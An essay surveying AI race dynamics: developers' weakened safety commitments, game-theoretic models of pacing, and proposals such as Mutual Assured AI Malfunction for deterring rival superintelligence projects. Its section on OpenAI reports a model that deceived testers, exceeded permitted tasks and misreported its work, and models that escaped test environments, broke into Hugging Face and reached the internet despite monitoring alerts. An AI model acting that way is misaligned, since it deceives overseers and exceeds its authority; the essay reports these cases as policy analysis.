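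In 2023, Anthropic promised to pause development if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level of danger, according to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) still described a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without such safeguards, although the company had always reserved the right to revise its promises if others did not make similar ones. Anthropic dropped the commitment in February 2026. Firstpost reported that the company attributed the decision to "heightened competition" and a lack of effective regulation. According to Semafor, an executive told *Time* that unilateral commitments made no sense if competitors were "blazing ahead".

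The version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) in force since July replaces the old promise with three promises that depend on rivals. They mostly concern "highly capable" models, roughly those that could replace Anthropic's own researchers or dramatically speed up AI progress.

- If Anthropic is about to have such a model and has clear evidence that no rival soon will, it will delay until it can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained, but only for as long as it believes it has a significant lead.
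- If it has strong evidence that every rival at that level can make such an argument, it will match their precautions, and delay if it must.
- If a rival adopts a clearly better precaution that Anthropic could copy at similar cost, it will make a significant effort to do so, without promising any delay.

None of these promises requires a delay when a careless rival is close behind, which is the most important case in the theory of racing. Anthropic writes that it would "strongly consider" pausing in other situations too, but this leaves the choice to the company. The first promise also resembles Armstrong and colleagues' result that a leader can be only as careful as its lead allows.

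Anthropic (2026) named competition as a reason for weakening a safety commitment. This is more direct evidence than any experiment with volunteers, but it does not show that competition made a model less safe. Anthropic also gave other reasons, saying that its tests often did not show whether a model had crossed a threshold, that governments had moved slowly, and that no company could build some of the strongest safeguards alone. It described the change as preparation for a situation it feared but thought had not yet arisen, in which one developer stops and less careful ones set the pace. The blogger thezvi, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, read the new policy as basically giving up on hard commitments, but thought it better to break them openly now than silently later.

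### Shorter safety reviews

A cut in testing would be more direct evidence of how developers behave than a change in written policy. In April 2025 the technology news site The Decoder noted reports that OpenAI had significantly shortened its safety reviews since releasing GPT-4 two years earlier. By then OpenAI was releasing models more often, and it wrote in its framework that its tests had to keep up. Every model the framework covers goes through automated tests, followed by slower expert examinations if an internal safety group asks for them.

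The length of a review alone doesn't show whether a developer took less care, because better tools can also make reviews shorter. It would help to know which tests the developer dropped, or which faults were found after release that a longer review would probably have caught. Even if evidence showed that the developer took less care, the reason might be something other than competition, such as wanting to earn revenue sooner.

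### OpenAI holds back a model

In September 2026 OpenAI dropped its planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra. Rai (2026), in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*, reported that the model was more deceptive in tests than its predecessor and sometimes went beyond the tasks it was permitted to do. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said that it "didn't quite meet the bar" on staying within its authority and on telling users what work it had done. According to Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns*, the model had become less likely to give up on hard tasks, and OpenAI had to weigh this persistence against the risk of unauthorised actions. The Free Press Journal's *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor'* called the decision a rare case of a major developer shelving a model on safety grounds.

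A company in a close race can therefore hold a model back. But an agent that misreports its work and exceeds its instructions is also a bad product, so OpenAI may have been protecting its sales as well as the public. This is the favourable case from the theory, in which the people at risk are the customers. OpenAI could also keep selling GPT-6 Astra, which it had released only weeks before.

Its handling of that earlier model is a harder test, because the main danger, cyberattacks, falls largely on people who are not OpenAI's customers. On 7 August, in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), OpenAI announced that it could not rule out that Astra had reached the Critical level. *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), also from OpenAI, describes what the company gave up that summer in response to this finding and an earlier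 security incident. It paused reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and reward, for two weeks on the models it meant to release, and put its largest planned run on hold. It also extended its monitoring, which used roughly 20% as much computing power as the work being monitored.

On 1 September OpenAI concluded that Astra met the Critical threshold. It released the model two days later with stronger protections, according to its *Safety overview* (2026). The release came 27 days after the first warning. Semafor's *OpenAI begins phased rollout of GPT-6 Astra model* (2026) reported that only businesses would get access at first, so that they could fix their own weaknesses. It also reported that OpenAI described the model as better than Anthropic's best.

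OpenAI showed costly restraint in this episode but also launched quickly, and outsiders cannot tell how long it would have waited if Anthropic had been a year behind. Accidents also explain much of the restraint. That summer, two OpenAI models had escaped their test environment and broken into Hugging Face, a platform for developers. On 20 September, Mint reported, another model in training got onto the internet. The monitoring system raised an alert after 15 minutes, but the run continued for about two and a half hours. OpenAI then halted training and tool use for its most powerful models until it had added precautions. By the time OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, it was under scrutiny for these failures, and its chief executive, Sam Altman, had joined Anthropic's Dario Amodei in calling for a slower pace.

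### Does good practice spread?

Amodei (2026) argues in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that competition can also make developers more careful, and calls this a "race to the top". One example is hiring, where Amodei asks recruits who join Anthropic because of a responsible practice to tell the companies they turned down. Amodei reports that after a few have done so, those companies "almost without fail" become much more interested in the practice. Amodei sometimes sees a similar effect through customers and the media, but accepts that the race to the bottom is "very real". Amodei also writes that a responsible company influences others most when it leads, but that being ahead speeds up the whole field.

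The essay gives no example of such a practice, no figures on recruits and no company that changed course, and Amodei has an obvious interest in the conclusion. Other evidence supports part of the claim. Anthropic says that OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar safety frameworks within a few months of its own in 2023. This is again Anthropic's account, and the similar timing could mean that all three companies were reacting to the same advances in AI.

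The footnotes to OpenAI's 2025 framework are better evidence. In them, OpenAI acknowledges that its reports on capabilities and safeguards parallel Anthropic's policy, and that a framework from Meta informed its criteria for choosing which dangers to track. Semafor also saw a resemblance between the phased release of GPT-6 Astra and Anthropic's earlier restriction of access to its Mythos model, but this does not prove imitation.

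Safety practices seem to spread between rivals, but none of this evidence shows that competition for recruits or customers is the cause. Engineers read one another's publications, and a company may copy a reporting format because it is useful. A proper test would track particular practices and check whether the companies that lost the most recruits over them were the first to adopt them. It would also have to track which practices get weaker, because competitors can influence a framework in both directions at once. OpenAI added its exception for careless rivals in the same document that credits Anthropic and Meta.

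Since then, laws have made the spread of good practice harder to interpret, because two companies that adopt the same precaution may now both just be following the law. California and the European Union have rules on how developers manage severe risks, and in May 2026 OpenAI (2026) published a separate framework to show how its practices fit those rules.

### No developer without rivals

Every frontier developer has competitors, so nobody can compare one with a similar company that has none. A developer without competitors might test for longer, but it might also grow careless, because disappointed customers could not switch to a competitor and no other company would show that a better safeguard is possible.

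Comparing the same company over time does not isolate the effect of competition. Competition grew fiercer between 2023 and 2026, but models also became more dangerous, automated testing improved, serious incidents occurred and governments passed laws. Any of these could change how careful a company is, and some push in opposite directions. Comparing companies with each other is difficult for a different reason, which is that a company's level of care may affect whether it gets ahead. If the leading company is the least cautious, being ahead may have made it so, but it may also have gained its lead by taking less care.

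Researchers could learn more from surprise releases. When a rival releases a strong model without warning, they could check whether other developers shorten the tests for launches already scheduled. If developers do this repeatedly, but keep to their testing plans when there is no surprise release, competition would be the likely cause. Checking this would require dated records of what each company tested and for how long. OpenAI has promised to publish the scope of its tests and the reasons for its decisions on major releases, but the promise does not explicitly include how long the tests took.

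## Can rivals slow down together without being forced?

Developers who take risks partly because their rivals do might hold back if their rivals also held back. At the World Economic Forum in January 2026, an interviewer asked Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, whether he would support a pause if every competitor joined. He replied, "I think so." Anthropic's Dario Amodei agreed but said an enforceable agreement would be very hard to reach. In *Racing to Ruin*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) start from this exchange and ask what stops two companies from slowing down when both would like to.

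In most of the race models discussed so far, each side chooses once, so nobody can respond to a rival's restraint. Newer models either let rivals respond to one another or compare what they would choose freely with what would happen under a rule that binds them all.

### Two companies and a rising safety line

In *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, September 2026), two companies each choose a speed between 0 (pausing) and 1 (racing), and can change it at any moment. A company's capability is the sum of its past speeds. The safety line, which is the highest capability that carries no danger, rises at a fixed rate *g*, between 0 and 1, whatever the companies do. A disaster, which would end both companies' profits for good, can happen only while the more capable company is above the line. The hazard, meaning the rate at which the disaster occurs given that it has not yet occurred,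 depends on how far the leader is above the line and never falls as that distance grows.

A company's profit grows at rate *α* (alpha) with its own capability and shrinks at the smaller rate *β* (beta) with its rival's. If both race, profits grow at *α* − *β*. If both pace, moving along the safety line at speed *g*, profits grow at only *g*(*α* − *β*), but without danger. Joint pacing is therefore worth at least as much as joint racing once the hazard reaches the growth that pacing gives up:

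(1 − *g*)(*α* − *β*).

This comparison uses the "effective" hazard, the constant rate that would give racing the same value as it has under the actual danger, which may rise over time. If *g* is 0.5 and *α* − *β* is 0.2 a year, the threshold is 0.1, or roughly a 10% chance of disaster in a year of racing.

Pacing becomes an equilibrium at the same threshold, because below it either company can guarantee itself a better outcome by racing than it would get if both paced. Racing stops being an equilibrium when the hazard exceeds a higher threshold, (1 − *g*)*α*. Suppose a company is slightly ahead and expects its rival to race whatever happens. If it slows to the safety line until the rival catches up, it gives up growth of (1 − *g*)*α* but escapes the hazard for a while. If the hazard is larger than the lost growth, the company does better by slowing down, even though its rival keeps racing.

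The table applies these formulas to an example in which *α* is 0.5, *β* is 0.3, the discount rate is 30% a year and the hazard is the same at any distance above the line. Payoffs are in years of current profit. The last column gives the longest time a company could hide its progress without making pacing unstable.

| Hazard per year | Both pace | Both race | Equilibria | Longest hiding time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
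| **0.05** | 5.0 | 6.7 | Racing only | None |
| **0.15** | 5.0 | 4.0 | Racing or pacing | 1.8 years |
| **0.30** | 5.0 | 2.5 | Pacing only | Any |

In the middle row, both companies prefer pacing, but each will race if it expects the other to. In the top row, both expect to earn more by racing, even after allowing for the danger, so trusting each other would not make them slow down. However, they count only their own lost profits. A 5% yearly chance of disaster might be acceptable to the companies but unacceptable to everyone else.

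The bottom row is less reassuring than it looks because, under the pacing strategy, companies race if they are already too far above the safety line. They would lose too much growth by pausing, and their existing systems would stay dangerous until safety caught up. In the example, two evenly matched companies would wait at most about a year at a hazard of 0.15 and 2.3 years at 0.30, and both would keep racing if safety research needed longer. Companies that put off pacing can therefore lose the chance to do it voluntarily. Faster safety research helps by shortening the wait and lowering both thresholds.

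### Hidden progress and doubtful rivals

Developers often use a model internally before they release it. Fudenberg and Koh represent this with a lag *L*, during which a new capability earns no profit, creates no danger and is invisible to the company's rival. A company that secretly races gains a lead of *L*(1 − *g*) before its rival notices. It keeps that lead even if the rival then races too, so a longer lag makes cheating more attractive.

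At a hazard of 0.15, pacing in the example can be sustained with lags of up to 1.8 years. At 0.11, just above the lower threshold, the limit is only about four months. If the companies start level, joint racing is also an equilibrium at any lag and any level of danger, because a company that slows down alone leaves its rival to set the frontier. Fudenberg and Koh suggest that companies could shorten the lag by letting outside evaluators, such as the research organisation METR, track their internal models.

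This is compatible with Armstrong and colleagues' finding that teams can take more risks when they know each other's capabilities. Those teams choose only once, so they may gamble because of what they know, but they cannot use it to punish a cheat. Companies that can change speed later can use such information to punish a cheat, though it may also lead them to gamble.

Even then, openness has a drawback. *Racing to Ruin* models a race between two companies in which a company that stops can never restart. If each sees immediately when the other stops, and both know the other is rational, they stop by a definite point, because whichever stops first can count on the other to follow. If news of a stop travels slowly enough, both may race until disaster strikes. Fudenberg and Koh then suppose that a rival might be the kind that never stops, in a setting where two rational companies would both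 gain by stopping immediately. With little trust that the other is rational, every equilibrium ends in disaster. With moderate trust, the companies may either stop immediately or race to the end, and with high trust, two rational companies are very unlikely to race forever. At moderate trust, quicker detection can at first make things worse, because a company loses less by waiting for the other to stop first, and a company that plans to wait no longer stops on its own.

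### Three companies and a common rule

Fudenberg and Koh show when restraint is possible, but their formulas don't estimate how much it would slow companies down. Gan's model of three companies estimates this for one scenario. In that scenario, a rule that sets the same research share for all three would stretch the 18-month race described earlier to 69 months and cut the risk of catastrophe from 75% to 5.8%. If every company also had to use 25% of its computing power for safety research, the risk would be 4.1%.

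These figures are illustrative. Gan's starting scenario comes from the AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* (2026), which gives its numbers "for the sake of example" and stresses that both the speed and the danger are uncertain. Gan adds assumptions, including that computing power doubles every six months.

That assumption explains how such a strict rule can still allow progress. The rule cuts capabilities research from 50% of each company's computing power to 0.06%, but after 69 months of doubling, 0.06% is more than all the computing power the company had at the start. The model does not account for who would pay for this growth while AI models improved so slowly. It also assumes that safety knowledge builds up with time. If it didn't, delay would only prolong the danger, and Gan finds that companies would not slow down at all, whether they were racing or following a common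 rule.

### The contest and the ignored danger

Two forces push the companies beyond the speed that suits them jointly. One is the contest for a commercial prize, and the other is the hazard externality, the danger that each company's speed creates for the others. Gan compares the two forces by asking how much safer a month's delay must make the world before a company accepts it. The measure is the total of all the monthly hazards, so 1% means that the delay lowers this total by 0.01. Under a common rule, a month is worth waiting if it brings at least *r*, the monthly discount rate. A racing company demands

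*N* × *r* + *κ* × (*N* − 1) × *π*,

where *N* is the number of companies, *κ* (kappa) is how much a month's head start improves the odds of winning, and *π* is the prize's share of what the companies have at stake. Gan sets *N* at 3, *r* at 0.25%, *κ* at 7.5% and *π* at one half, which gives about 8.3%. Impatience accounts for 0.25 points of this. The externality adds 0.5, because each company counts only a third of the danger it creates, and the contest adds 7.5. A racing company therefore turns down many delays that would be well worth it for the three together.

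The contest's share of the resulting risk is harder to state because the two forces multiply each other, so the share depends on which one Gan removes first. Removing the contest first closes 91% of the gap between 75% and 5.8%, while removing it after the externality closes only 39%, for an average of 65%. In a milder scenario, racing carries a 25% chance of catastrophe and the common rule lowers it to 3.8%. The contest then accounts for 69% of the gap if removed first and 20% if removed second, or 44% on average, so the externality matters more when the danger is smaller.

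In Gan's model, fear restrains companies, but a sufficiently decisive prize overrides it. Gan fits the strength of the contest in each scenario so that the companies always race at the same speed, so comparing the scenarios does not directly show the effect of fear, but the fitted values suggest it. In the 25% scenario, the contest needs to add only about 1 point to keep the companies racing. If companies facing the 75% danger competed no harder than that, Gan's figures imply that they would put between 0.3% and 3% of their computing power into capabilities research, compared with 50% when they race.

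If the risk at full speed were below about 12%, the companies would move at least as fast as in the main scenario even without a contest. Gan cites surveys in which the median AI researcher put the risk at 5% to 10%. Those surveys did not ask about a full-speed takeoff, which should be more dangerous than AI development in general. Still, a company that relied on such figures would hurry even if there were no prize for winning.

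### One company's restraint, open publication and audits

If one of the three companies adopts the 0.06% share alone, its rivals cut their own research only from 50% to 35% of computing power, and the risk falls from 75% to 57%. That reduction is 27% of what the same rule would achieve if it bound everyone. Most of it comes from the company's own slowdown, since the risk would fall to about 61% even if its rivals did not react. A promise by all three to follow the rule would not last, because each could gain by speeding up again.

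Full open publication works much better in the model. If every company publishes its capability findings at once, all three work from the same frontier and none can get ahead, which removes both the contest and the externality. When findings are private, a company's extra research brings forward its own success by its full effect but adds only a third as much to the industry's danger. Publishing the findings cuts the effect on its own success to a third as well, so each company weighs delay as the three would jointly, and together they settle on the 0.06% share.

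In practice, companies would fall well short of this by releasing findings late or keeping some back, which would restore part of the competition. Foreign rivals could also read whatever the companies published. Gan leaves foreign readers out of the calculation, so the result does not show that releasing powerful models openly would be safe.

Audits of safety controls, such as those in the White House Accord that six companies signed in September 2026, do neither of these things. They may lead a company to spend more on safety, but they don't change its reward for speed. In Gan's model, the risk is 54% even with the 25% safety requirement described earlier, but falls to 4.1% when a limit on speed is added. Gan did not model the quality of the audits, so an audit that uncovered a dangerous fault could do more good than the model estimates.

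A common rule also has to cover all serious competitors. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) adds a foreign rival that is six months behind and would need 12 months to catch up if the leading country halted, in line with the AI Futures Project's estimate for China. If this rival races, the leading country would lose its lead after about 14 months under a domestic rule of 0.06%. With safety spending unchanged, the best constant research share that keeps the lead is 2.5%, which leaves a 57% chance of catastrophe worldwide, compared with 80% if both countries race. The 5.8% in the three-company model therefore depends on having no serious competitor outside the rule.

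### When states might choose a moratorium

Governments could bind all their own companies, but they would need a reason to do so while another state raced. Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, argue that self-interest could be that reason. In their model, two states compete to build artificial superintelligence, AI that greatly exceeds human ability in nearly all economically relevant fields. For each state, winning safely is worth 1, a rival's safe win is worth 1 − *W*, and a catastrophe is worth −*C*, where *C* can be greater than 1. A state can race, with a 15% chance of catastrophe if it wins, or pause, which removes that risk but makes it less likely to win.

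Let *q* be the chance that the rival wins when both make the same choice, *s* the safety of racing (0.85), and *σ* (sigma) the amount of luck in the race. Write *B* for (1 − *s*)/*σ*. A state will pause alongside a rival that pauses if

*C* ≥ *qW*(1 − *e*^(−*B*)) / (1 − *s*) − 1,

and will pause even against a rival that races if

*C* ≥ *qsW*(*e*^*B* − 1) / (1 − *s*) − 1.

Here *e* is the mathematical constant, about 2.718. For evenly matched states with *W* at 1 and *σ* at 0.1, these thresholds are 1.6 and 8.9. Both states race if the harm from a catastrophe is less than 1.6 times the value of winning, and both pause if it is more than 8.9 times that value. In between, either outcome can last, and the states need to trust each other, as companies do in the middle row of the earlier table.

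Unequal states pause at different values of *C*. If the leader would win 88% of the time in an equal contest, it pauses once *C* reaches about 1.4, whatever its rival does, but the weaker state keeps racing until *C* reaches 3.6. Roussel and colleagues call the range between these values "subversion" because the weaker state exploits the leader's caution.

The thresholds are also lower when winning matters less or luck matters more. Doubling *σ* to 0.2 lowers the two thresholds for equal states from 1.6 and 8.9 to 0.8 and 2.2. Roussel and colleagues interpret *σ* as uncertainty about whether superintelligence is possible at all, but this does not quite fit their formulas, in which one of the two states always wins.

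A more serious problem is that when both states "pause" in this model, one of them still gets a perfectly safe superintelligence, and equal states each have an even chance of getting it. This is closer to careful development than to a moratorium, which would delay superintelligence for both, perhaps for decades. If states value having the technology soon, the thresholds for a real moratorium would be higher.

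Roussel and colleagues argue that governments increasingly see the danger, citing open letters, opinion polls and the safety institutes that several countries have set up since November 2023. This evidence doesn't measure *C*, which compares catastrophe with the value of winning, because a government may come to fear catastrophe more while also caring more about winning. The White House plan opens with a race for "global dominance", which suggests that the White House still values winning highly.

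### What must rivals believe about the danger?

Each model makes restraint depend on a different belief. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, companies hold back only if the hazard exceeds the profit growth they would give up by doing so. A disaster costs them only their future profits, so only its likelihood matters. Roussel and colleagues instead fix the likelihood at 15% and vary the severity. A state that considers extinction far worse than defeat may therefore choose restraint at a probability of disaster at which a company would keep racing. In Gan's model, three companies slow down only if they recognize the danger and also believe that a head start is worth little.

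Whether rivals slow down also depends on what they believe about each other. Where racing and slowing down together can both be stable outcomes, a company that fears disaster will still race if it thinks its rival does not share that fear or will not notice its restraint in time. Two rivals may each privately prefer to slow down without ever learning that the other does too.

More fear does not always help rivals slow down together. In Gan's model of a pause between two countries, each deters the other from cheating by threatening to resume development if it discovers a secret programme. That threat is credible only if the country making it would be better off resuming than waiting. In the 75% scenario, a race would at first be so dangerous that the leading country would rather wait, so it could not deter its rival. Safety research makes the threat credible after about six months.

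The agreement can then last only until month 10. Both countries' computing power keeps growing during the pause, so a secret programme needs less and less time to catch up, and monitoring good enough to deter it eventually costs more than the agreement is worth. In the 25% scenario the threat is credible from the start, but the countries gain so little from cooperating that they would stop paying for monitoring almost immediately. If monitoring cost half as much, that agreement could last about five months. When Gan assigns the countries perceived risks of 10% if they cooperate and 40% if they race, the agreement lasts almost 19 months.

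In Fudenberg and Koh's model, companies do not face this problem when danger is high, because the leader is willing to pace without any threat and its rival prefers to do the same once it has caught up. Gan, however, assumes that overtaking the frozen leader is valuable in itself, so a follower may still want to break out. So whether greater fear makes restraint more stable depends partly on what a country could do with a temporary lead.

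Statements like those of Hassabis and Amodei are weak evidence that both sides would slow down if they trusted each other, since a company that thought the danger was small could say the same thing in the hope of slowing its rivals. A company would be more convincing if it let outsiders track its unreleased models, because doing so would hurt a company that planned to race in secret.

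## Could fear of a rival's AI lead to sabotage or war?

A government that cannot persuade a rival to slow its AI development might try to stop it by force. Political scientists have long studied a similar decision, whether to attack a country before it becomes too strong. Their theory helps show when fear of a rival's AI would be dangerous.

### Why states fight when a deal would cost less

The political scientist James Fearon argued in *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995) that because war destroys things both sides could have kept, there should almost always be a deal that both prefer to fighting. Suppose two states are dividing $100. Either can start a war that costs each of them $20, gives each an even chance of winning, and leaves everything to the winner. War is then worth $30 to each state on average (half of $100, minus $20), so both would do better with any split that gives each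 more than $30. A theory of war has to explain why they would fail to agree on one.

One reason is that states hide what they know. Before the Russo-Japanese War of 1904, Japan's leaders knew from good intelligence that Russia was weaker in the region than the Russians believed. Japan could not use this knowledge to get a better deal. The Russians had no reason to believe a boast, and revealing how Japan planned to win would have made the plan less likely to work.

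A commitment problem can cause war even if both sides know everything. It arises when one side is about to become stronger and cannot credibly promise to keep a bargain afterwards. Suppose the two states now share $100 a year for ten years, and a war in the first year would decide who gets all $1,000. At even odds, and with the same costs, war is worth $480 to each, so both would prefer to split the money evenly and get $500.

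Now suppose that one state's chance of winning will drop from 50% to 10% after the first year. From then on, a war over the remaining $900 would be worth only $70 to it, so its rival has no reason to leave it more than that. Even if the rival gives up all of the first year's income, the declining state ends up with $170, which is less than it would get by fighting at once. The rival would promise an even split to avoid war, but it would gain by breaking the promise later, and no court could stop it.

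In this invented example, concessions in the first year could make up for the loss if the declining state's chance fell only to 45%. Concessions could also keep the peace if its chance fell by 4 percentage points every year, reaching 14% in the tenth, because the rival could compensate it a little at a time. Shifts are dangerous when they are large and sudden. The cost of war also matters, because if it rose above $400 for each side, the declining state would do better to take the first year's $100 and accept its decline.

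Powell (2006) showed that much the same thing happens when states bargain over something that affects their future bargaining power, such as the fate of Czechoslovakia in 1938. Advanced chips may be another example, since a country that lets its rival have more of them now may have to accept a worse deal later.

### A rival about to build AGI

Suppose country B expects country A to build AGI first. B has reason to attack only if it also expects the lead to bring A large and lasting power. In a chapter on such attacks in *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security*, a collection by Kreps, Brundage and colleagues (2025), RAND political scientist Karl Mueller reports that enthusiasts have claimed AGI could bring irresistible military and cyber power, defences against nuclear attack, explosive economic growth, and the means to manipulate a rival's political system. If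 B believes even part of this, its best chance to act is before A succeeds. A could promise to share the benefits, but B would have little reason to trust that promise because A could break it once B was too weak to object.

B also needs an attack that would work without doing B more harm than it could bear, and this is the weakest part of the argument for war. The United States and China both have nuclear weapons, so a war between them could easily harm either country more than coming second would. In *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) find it hard to imagine either country going to war over an activity that looks harmless. They add that leaders may dismiss superintelligence as science fiction, and that an attack might fail to destroy the rival's programme.

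However, Rendall and colleagues point out that the United States risked nuclear war in the Cuban missile crisis of 1962 rather than accept an unfavourable shift in power. They think an attack would be most likely if a rival's AI systems were visibly and rapidly improving themselves. A race could also make a war more likely without being its main cause. For example, China and the United States could already come into conflict over Taiwan's disputed status, and Taiwan produces a large share of the world's advanced chips.

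Sabotage is more tempting than open war because the attacker may lose very little. In the example's terms, a state that would never pay $400 to prevent its decline might still pay $20 for a fair chance of delaying it. But the victim could retaliate, and the conflict could grow.

### Mutual Assured AI Malfunction

In early 2025, Dan Hendrycks, director of the Center for AI Safety, proposed with Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang that states could use this temptation to keep the peace. They called the resulting standoff Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM). The name echoes mutual assured destruction (MAD), the nuclear standoff in which neither side can attack without being destroyed in return.

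MAIM is partly a forecast. Delaney's *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* summarises it as the claim that great powers will forcibly prevent their rivals from racing to superintelligence, through cyberattacks on data centres or strikes on computing and energy infrastructure. They would do so because a rival could dominate everyone else if it controlled its system, and would put everyone in danger if it lost control, so even its allies would have cause for alarm.

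In *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) propose sabotage as a policy. They recommend that states agree on a ladder of escalation, so that a government worried about a rival's AI project has options between doing nothing and bombing it. The lower steps are covert interference that slows the training of a model, and the highest is physical damage to the infrastructure. Each step up would show more alarm and more willingness to go further. They argue that if states expect this response, they will not make a bid for dominance in the first place.

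For this to work, states must be able to see what their rivals are doing and disrupt it, and they need some shared idea of what would provoke them. Hendrycks and Khoja argue that disruption is currently feasible because frontier data centres are too large and hot to hide easily underground, most developers have lax security, and the supply chains for the best chips are fragile. Their main red line is an "intelligence recursion", in which fully autonomous AI systems carry out AI research and each generation builds the next.

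These conditions may not last, according to *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (Barnett and Scher, 2025). The two researchers judged that visibility and the potential for sabotage were both probably high as long as training required many thousands of advanced chips. They also argued that security must be strong enough to keep terrorists and other groups from stealing a model, but weak enough for foreign governments to look inside and interfere. They rated the risk of war under such a standoff as high, compared with medium if governments leave AI largely to private companies. These ratings are their own judgement, and both favour an international halt.

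### Would the threat work?

Deterrence normally works by ensuring that taking an action would leave a country worse off than abandoning it. Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr, three researchers at RAND, object that MAIM fails to do this, because a country that gives up its AI programme loses about as much as one whose programme is sabotaged, while a country that carries on might succeed. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that the threat is useful even against a country determined to race. Such a country would have to spend heavily on protecting its project, might choose less alarming methods, and would reveal its intentions by refusing to negotiate. Their reply is a reasonable defence of the weaker claim that threats might slow a race or change its course, but it doesn't show that threats would prevent one.

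The critics also doubt that anyone could carry out the threat. Mazarr's *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* argues that neither country could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland without using nuclear weapons. Hendrycks and Khoja's case for feasibility mostly concerns individual projects, which are easier to disrupt than a whole national industry. But a country that lost one training run could start another, so the saboteur would have to keep succeeding while its victim learned to defend itself.

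In *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, Wildeford and Delaney point out that nuclear deterrence has a clear red line, since everyone knows what a nuclear attack is. In *Refining MAIM*, David Abecassis of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute likewise finds that MAIM in its present form does not meet the usual conditions for stable deterrence. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that red lines need not be precise. American generals have suggested that a sufficiently destructive cyberattack on critical infrastructure could bring a nuclear response, and no rival has tested exactly where that limit lies.

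The comparison is only partly convincing. A country would notice if its power grid failed, but a recursion would take place inside a rival's data centres, where it would be harder to detect. It would also be hard to say when one had begun. Rendall and colleagues note that AI coding agents already play a crucial role in building AI, so the move to full autonomy may be a matter of degree. Abecassis warned that a recursion might reach superintelligence within days or weeks, before anyone could respond. Hendrycks and Khoja say most projections put this at months to years, and suggest that better monitoring would let states agree on earlier red lines if they needed more time.

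Wildeford and Delaney also doubted that MAIM could match nuclear deterrence in ensuring retaliation or identifying an attacker. Hendrycks and Khoja respond that it needs neither, because states would strike pre-emptively and the fear of sabotage can deter a state no matter who carries it out. They compare this with American efforts to stop Iran's nuclear programme. But Iran could not respond with nuclear weapons, as China or the United States could.

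Mazarr worries most about countries striking in advance. The Cold War standoff was stable because neither side could gain by attacking first, but MAIM would make early attacks a normal tool of policy. Each country would have to watch the other's research for signs of a breakthrough and might act on a false alarm. Mazarr and the other RAND critics called this a "hair-trigger balance of AI terror".

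Hendrycks and Khoja agree that poor intelligence and sudden advances could cause a war, but they blame the race to superintelligence, which would create these dangers with or without MAIM. Barnett and Scher's ratings partly support this, since they also rate the risk of war as high if the United States government races for dominance. But a doctrine like MAIM can still add to the danger, because governments that openly plan for sabotage will prepare more of it, and their rivals will be more inclined to mistake an ordinary fault for an attack.

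### Making an attack pointless or unnecessary

Mueller sets out three broad ways to avert an attack on an AI programme. A state can protect the programme so that an attack is unlikely to succeed, threaten to punish the attacker, or offer rivals enough that they prefer peace. Each has its own weakness:

- Protection includes concealing sites, strengthening defences and spreading work over more places. The state pays for most of it in advance, and an attacker can look for whatever it has left exposed.
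- Punishment is a strong deterrent against large attacks, because the attacker would be obvious and could expect a severe response. It works less well against small or secret ones, although an attack that is easy to hide may also do little damage.
- Reassurance can include openness about research, shared technology or even leaving some data centres vulnerable on purpose. The rival must believe that the benefits will continue, which brings back the commitment problem.

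States will probably combine these approaches, but some measures conflict. A country cannot fully protect its data centres while leaving them exposed to reassure its rival, and weapons it keeps for retaliation may look like preparation for an attack. Mueller therefore favours measures with few such drawbacks, including backup capacity and better ways to identify attackers.

RAND's *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) develops the protective approach further. It proposes that the United States make its AI industry more resilient and prepare to counter new military capabilities that rivals build with AI. "Rideout" means surviving the transition to AGI whatever course it takes. The strategy does not aim to win the race or limit its pace, so it does little to reduce the pressure on developers to cut back on safety.

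Mazarr's alternative puts more emphasis on restraint. The United States and China would formally promise not to attack each other's AI programmes, while improving their intelligence gathering, investing enough that neither fell far behind, and making their societies more resilient. Mazarr accepts that there is too little trust for promises alone to be enough. The proposal relies mainly on resilience, which would preserve each side's ability to retaliate after any attack.

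This plan assumes that superintelligence will arrive through many small steps, with progress in some fields much faster than in others. If so, no single moment would threaten either country with complete defeat. The bargaining example supports this reasoning, because the declining state could accept a gradual loss of power but not a sudden one. It also suggests that if AI research sped up enough for one country to pull far ahead within months, promises of restraint would become harder to keep at the time they were most needed.

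The two sides also disagree about whether a country should protect its data centres. Under MAIM, heavy protection is alarming because it could shield a bid for dominance, and Hendrycks and Khoja advise against hardening that rivals might see as a drastic escalation. In Mazarr's view and under the Rideout strategy, protection is stabilising because it leaves rivals less to gain from an attack. Which view is right depends largely on how decisive an advantage the first superintelligence would give. A well-defended project that offers only a modest advantage would not threaten other countries' survival, but one that could soon overpower every other country might provoke an attack before its defences were ready.

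### A long wait or a fast race?

Kreps and Brundage disagree in the same collection about whether reaching AGI quickly would be safer. Kreps argues that the greatest danger is a long period in which states know that powerful AI is coming but can't tell how far their rivals have got. The United States and the Soviet Union went through repeated crises between 1945 and 1962, when each was deeply uncertain about the other. Faster development could shorten the period of uncertainty over AI if governments could follow one another's progress through published tests, computing use and other signs. Kreps adds that AGI might help leaders predict how a rival would react to a sanction or a blockade.

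Brundage thinks speed itself is the danger, because companies and states in a hurry neglect safety and security, and a sudden advance could convince a government that it must strike before it is too late. Mutual assured destruction became fairly stable only after years of diplomacy, military contacts and agreed precautions, whereas the balance in AI could change within weeks or months.

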